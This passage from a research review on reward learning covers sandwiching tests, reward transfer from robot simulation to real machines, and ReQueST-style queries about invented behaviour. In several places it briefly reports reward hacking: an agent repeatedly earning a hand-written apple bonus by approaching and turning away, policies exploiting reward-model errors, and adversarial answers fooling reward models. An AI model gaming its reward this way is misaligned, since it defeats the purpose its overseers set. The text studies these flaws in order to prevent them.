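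The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, as the hopeful view would predict. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalized. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed any. That comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers submitted ideas without testing them.

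Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Every success in the study, including those on unseen tests, is a better score on a benchmark or automated audit. The agents therefore carried their gains from one measurable task to another, which is useful for the crisp part of alignment research. The fuzzy part is judging whether the measurements capture how a model would behave when the stakes are high, and people had already made that judgment when they chose the benchmarks.

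Another approach is to make open-ended tasks easier to check. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a policy for including key terms from a good reference answer and matching features of its style, such as length. On five benchmarks of open-ended requests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 when trained with a leading reward model. But the method requires a good answer to every training prompt, which nobody has for an unsolved research problem.

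### Tests with answers that the judges lack

To get direct evidence on hard-to-supervise tasks, researchers need a stand-in task that is hard for the judges in the experiment but has an answer the researchers can find out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in.

One possible test uses tasks that only experts can score. Researchers would train a reward model on non-experts' labels, with or without AI assistance, and compare its choices with experts' choices. The data from Bao and colleagues comes close to allowing this. On novelty in biology, the general reward model scored 49% and the one trained on biologists' ratings scored 69%. The test would also need a reward model trained on non-experts' ratings of the same hypotheses. If that model scored 59%, non-experts' ratings would have recovered half the gap, by the measure that Hase and colleagues used for exam questions. The two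 existing models differ in size as well as training, so a proper test would start all three from the same base model.

Such a test, known as sandwiching, could show whether lay judgments carry over to expert work and which forms of assistance help. If a method failed, that would be a good reason not to trust it on anything harder. Success would be less conclusive, because the test treats the experts as right, and a method that brings lay raters up to the experts' level might also lead them to share the experts' mistakes. Leike likewise says that sandwiching works only for tasks with experts whom people can trust.

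The other kind of test uses finished research that the AI has not seen because it appeared after the training data ends. Researchers could train models on different proxies and compare how well each model predicts the findings or continues the project from its early notes. Older models would be good enough for some of these experiments, and more research has appeared since their training. The answer can come from an experiment's result rather than an expert's opinion, so the test could expose a false belief that all the experts held.

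Finished research is still an unusual sample, because it contains only questions that someone managed to answer, and some of the published answers are wrong. It also overrepresents positive results. Bao and colleagues found that 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science, from 2010 to 2025, contained no statement that an effect was absent. An AI that always predicted an effect would probably do well on a test drawn from such papers, even if it couldn't judge which ideas are true. Researchers could reduce the problem by including unpublished projects and failed experiments, if laboratories kept good enough records.

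Leike describes a third design that needs neither experts nor finished research. Researchers take a real answer, have a person or an AI insert a subtle flaw, and show each judge either the original or the altered version. They randomly choose which judges get help from an AI assistant. Since the researchers know what the flaw is, they can measure how much the assistant helps, even on a task that nobody could score as a whole. In an earlier study that Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or may leave traces in the wording that an assistant learns to spot.

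## Robots: rewards learned in simulation and used on real machines

Most people can tell whether a robot has picked up a cup, so labelling a robot's behaviour seldom takes specialist knowledge. In robotics, the gap between easy and hard cases is the gap between simulation and the real world. Developers like to collect labels in simulation, where a robot can make thousands of attempts without breaking anything or hurting anyone. But simulators simplify friction, weight and contact, so a real robot does things that never happened in the simulator, and a reward model trained on simulated behaviour may score them wrongly.

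### Moving the policy and moving the reward

Transfer from simulation can mean two things. In policy transfer, developers train a reward model and a policy in simulation and then move only the policy to the real robot, so the reward model never scores real behaviour. In reward transfer, the reward model does score real behaviour, for example to train a policy on the real robot or to detect failed attempts.

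Only reward transfer tests whether a reward model's judgments of simulated behaviour carry over to real behaviour. Policy transfer can succeed even if the reward model would misjudge real behaviour, as long as the movements it rewarded in simulation also work on the real machine. Policy transfer can also fail when the reward model is good, because real motors respond differently from simulated ones.

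### An invented example: the cup that slips

Suppose people compare clips of a simulated robot trying to pick up a cup. In the simulator every grasp holds, so each clip shows both a gripper closed on the cup and a lifted cup, or neither. If a reward model gives *a* points for the closed gripper and *b* points for the lifted cup, the comparisons determine only the sum *a* + *b*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that sum is about 3 if people prefer a success to a miss 95% of the time.

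The real robot can use two grips. The fast grip always closes on the cup but drops it 30% of the time. The careful grip misses the cup in 10% of attempts but never drops it. The table shows the average score that three reward models would give each grip.

| Reward model | Fast grip, simulated | Careful grip, simulated | Fast grip, real | Careful grip, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp only (a = 3, b = 0) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
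| Even split (a = 1.5, b = 1.5) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.55 | 2.7 |
| Lift only (a = 0, b = 3) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Cups actually lifted | 100% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

A policy trained in simulation with any of the three reward models learns the fast grip and then lifts the real cup 70% of the time. A test of policy transfer would therefore give the same result for all three. If developers continue training on the real robot, the lift-only and even-split models score the careful grip higher, which raises success to 90%. The grasp-only model still scores the fast grip higher and gives every dropped cup the maximum score.

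More simulated labels would not help, because the gripper and cup would agree in all of them. No pair here can reveal the shortcut, whereas 5 in 100 could in the earlier example of accuracy and polish. The split between a and b therefore depends on the model's design. A simple linear model that starts from zero divides the points evenly. A model that works from camera images may rely mostly on the gripper if the gripper is easier to see than the gap under the cup. If a is more than twice b, the fast grip scores higher on the real robot.

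### Which rewards fit the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of ambiguity in general. Even with unlimited data, several reward functions can fit equally well. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use.

One harmless ambiguity is potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward when action a takes the robot from state s to state s′. Let γ be the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Now choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states in which the task has ended. The shaped reward is

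R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when the robot's hand is next to the cup and 0 otherwise. Moving next to the cup adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10 points, which the discount reduces to 9, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole attempt, all the added and subtracted points cancel except −Φ for the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

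The gain and loss cancel only if the discount rate is the same in training and in use. If a developer later applies the shaped reward with γ at 0.8, the robot gains 9 points and loses only 8, so it earns a point for passing by the cup. With Φ at 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would earn 100 points from the same mismatch, which could outweigh the reward for the real task.

Demonstrations also don't show how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, because the demonstrator's choice depends on the average reward across them. If an outcome never happens, its reward could be anything. In the cup example's simulator, a cup never slips after the gripper closes on it, so any reward for a slip fits the demonstrations.

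### Why a small change in dynamics can matter

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, but several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how this ambiguity matters when the environment's dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to outcomes) change. If developers use the inferred reward in the environment where they learned it, the ambiguity is harmless under two standard models of how demonstrators choose, provided the model is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee exists once the dynamics differ, even in a single state. Reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can then disagree as much as any two reward functions can.

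The paper's example is a robot on a grid. In the slippery version, choosing "right" moves the robot right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. In the firm version, the robot always moves in the chosen direction.

One reward function that fits the illustration gives 1 point for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, choosing "right" gives an average reward of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so a demonstrator would behave the same way under either. The firm grid has no diagonal moves, so the robot goes right under the first function and left under the second.

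The theorem shows that a badly wrong reward function can fit the data, but not that training is likely to find it. The first function in the grid example is simpler, so a learning method that favours simple rewards would probably learn it. Skalse and Abate outline how the analysis could include such assumptions but leave specific results for later work. Favouring simplicity also wouldn't clearly help in the cup example, because rewarding a closed gripper is as simple as rewarding a lifted cup.

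### What varied environments add

Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. If two experts want the same thing but act under different dynamics, the true reward has to fit both. Earlier work had found when two experts whose exact policies are known determine the reward up to a constant, for rewards that depend only on the state and the action:

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

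P⁰ and P¹ are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, |S| is the number of states, and E is a matrix that assigns each state's value to every action in that state. Each block of the combined matrix describes the shaping changes that the demonstrations in one environment cannot rule out. The condition means that the only change consistent with the demonstrations in both environments is adding the same constant to every reward.

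Real data consists of a limited number of demonstrations, so the experts' policies are known only approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition is then too weak to guarantee that a learned reward transfers. In the paper's counterexample, actions have no effect on what happens next in one expert's environment and almost none in the other's. The true reward with its sign reversed fits both experts almost perfectly, although the rank condition holds. In a third environment where actions matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward performs very badly.

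Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two sets of dynamics are, based on the angles between the corresponding sets of shaping changes. A reward learned from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics transfers approximately to any dynamics, while one learned from a single expert does so only when the dynamics change slightly. Skalse and Abate find that even a small change removes the guarantee, but they use different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards, accept a small loss in performance, and exclude rewards that depend on an action's outcome, the kind of reward the grid example needs.

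In the cup example, it would help to add a slippery simulator, where the fast grip sometimes fails. A demonstrator who wants the cup lifted would use the fast grip in the firm simulator and the careful grip in the slippery one, while one who cared only about closing the gripper would use the fast grip in both. Varying the colour of the table would not distinguish between them. But if the demonstrator always picks the better grip, the switch to the careful grip shows only that b is more than half of a.

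### What comparisons determine instead

These results about new dynamics concern demonstrations, but comparisons provide different information. A person who compares a clip of a held cup with a clip of a slipping one judges the outcomes directly, so the labels can show how much each outcome is worth. In the Bradley–Terry model, the choice depends only on the difference between the two clips' total discounted rewards. Enough comparisons of behaviour sequences that start in the same state would therefore determine their totals up to a constant. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions whose totals agree in this way differ only by potential shaping, so they rank policies identically under any dynamics if the discount rate stays the same. In principle, a reward learned from comparisons in simulation could therefore transfer perfectly to a real robot.

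But the argument holds only if people compare every relevant sequence, including ones that are impossible in the simulator. If no clip shows a cup slipping, people can't mark it down. Developers can make the simulated cup slippery, and some methods for choosing comparisons also choose the dynamics for this purpose. Developers can also ask people to judge invented behaviour, as in a method called ReQueST.

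### Experiments that moved only the policy

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrained a reward model on preference comparisons from ten simulated tasks so that each new task would need fewer comparisons. Their method looks for starting parameters from which the model can learn a new task in a few training steps. They then adapted the model to six unseen tasks, such as closing a window. It needed about a twentieth of the comparisons used by PEBBLE, a method without such pretraining, and the resulting policies succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks.

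For the test on a real Franka Panda arm, the reward models and policies were trained in simulation, with labels calculated from the true reward. The arm had to reach a target or push a block to one. These are the average final distances from the target.

| Test on the real arm | Pretrained reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first target | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reaching, second target | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
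| Pushing, first target | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing, second target | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

This result shows policy transfer, since the reward model never scored the arm's real movements. The pretrained reward model carried over from old tasks to new ones, but within simulation and with new labels. Hejna and Sadigh write that its ability to adapt across larger gaps, including the one between simulation and reality, "remains in question".

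Three years later, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, tested a different way to save labels, again by moving only policies. Their reward has two parts:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a)).

The prior r⁰ is a rough reward available before any comparisons, such as a formula written by a person or a language model. The residual r′ is a correction learned from comparisons. The researchers trained policies in simulation on artificial preferences, then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts on the real arm.

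| Task | Simulated training steps | PEBBLE | With a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The large difference on Pick-and-Reach probably arose in simulation, where PEBBLE had made little progress on the task. The move to the real arm was also fairly easy. A camera system measured the block's position from a marker on it, so the policy received coordinates, as it had in the simulator, rather than unfamiliar images.

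A prior might also help with reward transfer, although Cao and colleagues did not test this. In the cup example, the comparisons do not determine the split between a and b. A prior that rewards only lifting the cup would set it correctly, and the labels would not train the residual to change it. But the labels would not correct a bad prior either. The prior for Pick-and-Reach rewarded a short distance between the hand and the block, which a gripper can achieve without lifting anything. In a simulated test, the residual overcame even a prior with its sign reversed, but there the labels directly contradicted the prior.

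### A reward moved between two real tasks

In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) transferred rewards from one task to another without a simulator. They wanted a robot to predict which part or tool a worker would need next. Nineteen graduate students each completed a 6-step assembly task and a 17-step model aeroplane in their preferred order. The researchers inferred each student's reward function from the shorter task and used it to predict their actions on the aeroplane.

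The reward was a weighted sum of six features. Two indicated whether a step used the same part or the same tool as the previous step. Each of the other four was the step's physical or mental effort multiplied by the share of the task already completed or still remaining, so the reward could reflect a preference for doing hard work late or early. Participants rated the effort of each action in a questionnaire.

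The transferred weights predicted 86.6% of the aeroplane actions, compared with 82.8% for random weights on the same features and 54.3% for picking at random among the allowed actions. The weights learned from each person therefore added 3.8 points, or about two thirds of an action per aeroplane. Most of the improvement over random choice came from the features the researchers had chosen and from planning with them. The transferred weights were more useful at the start, when three actions were possible and the method correctly predicted the first action for 11 of the 19 people.

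One participant left the propellers until last, apparently because they might break during later steps. The robot could not have learned this concern from the short task, because none of the six features represented fragility. It would have needed both a fragility feature and a demonstration of a task in which fragility mattered.

### Reward models trained on real recordings

By 2026, developers could avoid much of the gap between simulation and reality by training reward models on recordings of real robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a video of an attempt against its instruction, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The training set had 45,072 scored examples from many kinds of robot.

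On a test set that people had checked, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train policies on a real WidowX arm, on two tasks that were not in the training data. They compared the results with those from training in which a person rewarded successful attempts.

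| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

This tests a reward model directly on real behaviour, although the model was also trained on real behaviour. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the differences between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance, but the gains over the starting policy are too large to be explained that way.

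In a separate test on three simulated tasks, more accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Malik and colleagues had found almost no such link for language models. But the robot test mostly compared versions of one reward model at different stages of training, whereas Malik and colleagues compared models with different origins.

Real recordings can have the same cup problem as a perfect simulator. Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a closed gripper and a lifted cup still appear together. Lee and colleagues therefore made artificial failures from successful videos. For some, they kept the video but changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. A video that ends just after the gripper closes shows a closed gripper without a lifted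 cup, a combination missing from the simulator.

Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the 4-billion-parameter model's error from 0.845 to 1.450. This was worse than the 1.032 of the general model it was built from, probably because it had learned to give high scores to nearly everything outside one dataset. However, many failures in the test set were also artificial, which favours the version trained on artificial failures. On the part of the test with natural failures, the error was about the same whether the training data included artificial failures (0.806) or not (0.797). Both versions were also trained on natural failures from the same source.

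*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) relied more on comparisons. Its dataset has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including some made in simulation and many of failed attempts. It built the comparisons automatically by pairing successful attempts with failed ones, videos that matched an instruction with videos that didn't, and normal videos with versions that ran partly backwards. All clips had eight frames, so the model could not use length as a sign of quality. The model also learned to estimate progress in each frame.

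The researchers tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They scored its rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. A model trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that included no failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

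In one recording, which closely resembles the cup example, a robot drops a marker while carrying it towards a pen holder. Robometer's estimate of progress fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but Robometer also did better in a test of policy training. On a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% on one task, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake.

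### Whether simulation still matters

For common tabletop tasks, broad real data has probably made reward transfer from simulation less important. A developer who wants a robot to pick up cups can start from a reward model trained on recordings of many real robots handling many objects. But new tasks and robots can still differ greatly from the recorded ones. RoboReward 8B's average error was 0.665, but its error on recordings of one two-armed robot was 1.394.

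Simulation is still the safer source of some failures. Recording thousands of real accidents in which a robot spills boiling water or hits someone would be dangerous, and editing successful videos can't show what those accidents look like. In a simulated experiment, Liang and colleagues added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones, and Kendall's tau on unseen simulated tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.92. Simulated failures can therefore be useful, though this experiment didn't test the result on real robots.

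The large datasets also contain more information about whether a robot completed a task than about how people want it done. A person may prefer a slower movement or more distance from their face even when both attempts succeed, and Robometer's comparisons involved no new human judgments. The two experiments that moved policies to real arms also trained them on artificial labels. Of the studies described here, only the assembly experiment tested whether individual people's preferences carried over to another real task.

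None of these experiments used a reward model trained only in simulation to score real behaviour. Researchers could test this by training one model on simulated grasps that always hold and another on simulated grasps that sometimes slip, then using both to score real recordings of dropped cups. If the simulated slips are realistic enough, only the second model should reliably give those recordings low scores.

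## Asking people to judge invented behaviour before deployment

When a simulator never shows a dropped cup, developers can fill the gap in the labels by asking people to judge invented behaviour before the robot does anything similar. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". ReQueST searches for trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that would be useful for a person to label.

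### How ReQueST works

1. The developers record behaviour in the training environment without labelling it. Reddy and colleagues used random actions, but recordings of careful experts or past accidents would also work.
2. They train an environment model on the recordings. It predicts what follows each action and estimates how likely a whole trajectory is.
3. An optimizer adjusts an invented trajectory to raise an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a person's label would be.
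4. A person labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. The developers retrain the reward model and return to step 3, until the person is satisfied with what it scores high and low.
6. They deploy an agent that uses the environment model to look ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

These labels are categories, though the method could also use comparisons. The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers, and the reward is calculated from their average probabilities. In one test, a good step was worth 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore scored 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

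### Four reasons to ask for a label

Ideally, the search would find the trajectories whose labels would most improve the deployed agent. Calculating that improvement is impractical, so Reddy and colleagues used four acquisition functions as substitutes and generated a separate trajectory for each.

| The search looks for | How it measures this | Error it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Average KL divergence of the four classifiers' predictions from their mean | Cases that the existing labels leave open |
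| High predicted reward | Sum of the predicted rewards | Bad or useless behaviour that scores well |
| Low predicted reward | The same sum with its sign reversed | A wrong or incomplete idea of what is unsafe |
| Novelty | Distance from trajectories that already have labels | Mistakes in unfamiliar regions where the classifiers happen to agree |

In a simple navigation task, the reward model started with a few demonstrations of an agent moving up and to the right to reach a goal, and wrongly inferred that going past the goal was even better. The first searches for high predicted reward therefore produced positions in the far corner, and labelling these as neutral corrected the mistake before deployment. Later, the positions the model was most uncertain about lay around the edges of the goal and of a trap, so their labels taught it the shapes of both.

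### Keeping the invented behaviour realistic

A search that cares only about usefulness may produce nonsense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the environment model, and λ sets how much realism counts. In this invented example, the search has three candidate clips of a driving game.

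| Clip | J | log p | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| A skid onto the grass | 1 | −5 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| A car in empty white space | 3 | −50 | 3 | −2 | −47 |

With λ at 0, the search picks the white space, which a person can't judge sensibly and the agent is unlikely to encounter. With λ at 1, it picks ordinary driving, which would teach the reward model little. Only the middle value selects the skid. In a real driving test, a search for novelty with λ at 0 also headed for the white void at the edge of the map.

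The realism term also penalises events that are possible but rare. If a cup slips once in 1,000 grasps, including a slip lowers log p by about 6.9. If the recordings contain no slips, the environment model may assign them almost no probability. A large λ can therefore exclude the accidents that people most need to judge.

### Three tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, programs that supplied the correct labels. In two of the three tests, the starting states in deployment differed from those in training.

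| Test | Start in training | Start in deployment | Environment model | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Digits 5–9 | Digits 0–4 | Learned from images of all ten digits | Intermediate |
| Navigating to a goal | Far from a trap | Next to the trap | Written by the researchers | 0 |
| Car Racing, a video game | Same as in deployment | Same as in training | Learned from recorded driving | Infinite |

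An infinite λ means that every invented state had to follow from the environment model's predictions.

The researchers compared ReQueST with two baselines that collected labels only for real behaviour in the training environment. In one, an agent acted to maximise the reward predicted by the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' work. In the other, it acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as either baseline's. In the navigation task, its reward model detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

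The design of the navigation task explains much of this difference. An agent starting far from the trap rarely reached it, but ReQueST could show people a jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map. With λ set to 0 and the rules of movement written by hand, the test didn't require a learned environment model. The researchers describe this choice of λ as a sanity check. When they evaluated the digit and navigation models on the original starting states, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse.

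Car Racing was the only test with learned dynamics, and its starting states didn't change, so none of the tests showed that a learned environment model can generate useful situations beyond its training data. The dynamics were also the same in training and deployment in every test, so the results don't show how well the method would transfer from a simulator to a real robot.

Random samples from the same environment models also worked for digits and navigation, but needed more labels. Choosing trajectories with the acquisition functions made a larger difference in Car Racing. Leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt most there, because unsafe driving was otherwise rare in the data.

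### Real people and three-dimensional scenes

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, it could fall off the edge. The "real" environment was still a computer simulation.

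Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the environment model. Labelling took another 10 hours. The labellers drew a curve for each clip instead of choosing categories. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped sharply near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The other 200 came from searches for high and low predicted reward, so the study used only two of the four acquisition functions.

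The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent acting at random. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the contractors caused all the remaining ones by mistake while exploring. When the researchers repeated the process without the recordings of those mistakes, the final agent was about as safe. The environment model didn't need examples of falls because people could penalise the agent for getting close to the edge.

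That won't work for every accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where hardly anything separates a safe state from an unsafe one. They suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups and hoping the environment model generalizes to porcelain.

The researchers also wrote part of the reward by hand. Because the curves rewarded closeness to an apple, the best strategy would have been to stand next to one. They therefore added a bonus of 100 points when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and soon fell to 0.1 or below, as it would when the agent ate an apple. The agent sometimes earned this bonus repeatedly by approaching an apple and then turning away. The search for high-scoring behaviour used only the learned part of the reward, so it could not target this flaw.

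Checking the agent before deployment was also difficult. The reward model's error on held-out curves predicted the agent's performance poorly, so the researchers chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" environment, which a developer trying to avoid real accidents could not do.

### When people can't tell what they are seeing

In Rahtz and colleagues' invented clips, apples flickered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Labellers were instructed to draw a curve at 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. This trains the reward model to treat confusing scenes as neutral, even if some of them show an accident.

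In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) let people skip unclear questions. Two labellers compared clips from a learned version of Car Racing, and both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs. Their reasons included impossible scenery and ambiguous driving. When both answered, they agreed on 98% of pairs with at least one unsafe clip and 77% of pairs in which both clips were safe. Skipping avoids misleading labels but leaves the reward model without guidance on the skipped cases.

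The study also replaced ReQueST's search with a person who drove inside the learned simulator and deliberately visited unsafe places. Five minutes of driving supplied enough material, whereas ReQueST took over three minutes to synthesize a single 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best model. The person's clips were more varied and, with the same kind of labels, led to better driving, though the improvement could be chance (p = 0.06).

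A person can steer only toward failures they think of, but a search can find behaviour that nobody expected the reward model to score highly. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with human driving and adding a few rounds of search if the extra computation is acceptable.

Even varied clips can share a feature that a reward model can use as a shortcut. The agent coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. The recordings all used the original colours, so no question built from them would have shown whether the model was recognising the road or just its colour. The researchers suggest adding recordings with altered colours.

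### When the environment model is wrong

An environment model is least reliable where it has little data, which is where questions about invented behaviour could add most. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a weaker form of the problem. Short clips should therefore be more trustworthy, but they can leave out the consequences that make an action bad.

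In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) avoid poorly modelled regions by training several environment models and penalising behaviour where those models disagree. From the policies that could still be best, they pick two whose behaviour the reward models disagree about and ask for a comparison. In simulated sepsis treatment, this method needed 225 comparisons to reach a set standard, while asking about recorded treatments needed 642.

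The quality of the environment model affects how many labels people must supply. According to the paper's analysis, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²,

where ε is the acceptable loss in performance and ε_T is the loss due to the environment model alone. If the acceptable loss is 20 points, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons. The final policy also avoids poorly modelled regions, so it should rarely need accurate rewards there. But a robot may still end up in such a region if somebody bumps into it.

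People can also help repair the environment model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which an invented route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A person asked which route is better may choose the short one and reward an impossible action. The researchers instead ask which route is more realistic and use the answer to train the environment model, replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with each route's log-likelihood.

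Accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 answers about uncertain regions, and to 93.2% with the same number of untargeted answers. Learning the dynamics from scratch took about a million answers to match 1,000 observed transitions. A program that knew the true dynamics gave all the answers, so the study doesn't show how reliably people would spot errors in the dynamics.

Video models may make invented scenes easier to judge. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would show as it moved. People watched eight-second invented videos and marked whether the robot had succeeded. The team used these marks to rank eight versions of a robot policy accurately, although the predicted success rates were too low. The team also edited hazards into scenes,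 found potentially unsafe behaviour in the resulting videos, and reproduced examples on a real robot.

The team used the videos to evaluate policies, not to train a reward model. The rankings were correct despite low success rates, which is encouraging for comparisons because they need only the right order. But the rankings averaged over many videos, while a single misleading clip could make the label for one pair wrong.

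### Invented answers for language models

Inventing text doesn't require an environment model, because a generated answer can be judged directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines two of ReQueST's aims, high predicted reward and uncertainty, by training a language model to write answers that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. The method fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

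The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an invented answer marked as worse than an ordinary one. Policies could train against the improved reward models for three times as many steps before exploiting errors in the scores.

No person labelled these pairs. The researchers treated disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality, but their own test supports this only for extreme cases. Disagreement correlated at −0.70 with true quality among the invented answers, but only at −0.05 among ordinary ones. The method can therefore remove blatant errors with little effort, but it will miss a polished bluff that both reward models score highly.

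## Choosing comparisons for the setting where the reward will be used

With ReQueST, developers show people invented examples of what a robot might do later. That doesn't help if people can't judge that behavior. Developers then have to ask about easy cases, but they can still choose which ones, and some answers will be much more useful in deployment than others.

### Asking what reveals the most

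The usual acquisition function is information gain. The learner keeps a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability that depends on how well it fits the answers so far, and asks the question whose answer should narrow the set down most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

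H is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance between two. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The subtracted term is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate rewards. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person would know it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) points out that a choice between two options can provide at most one bit, so if the questions are poorly chosen, the person soon has to answer many more of them.

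Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. An older rule, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate speeds. It would select a comparison of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which splits the range in half but is a question nobody can answer reliably. Under volume removal, even a comparison between two identical movements counts as optimal. Information gain gives that comparison a score of zero, because the person is as unsure of the answer as the learner is.

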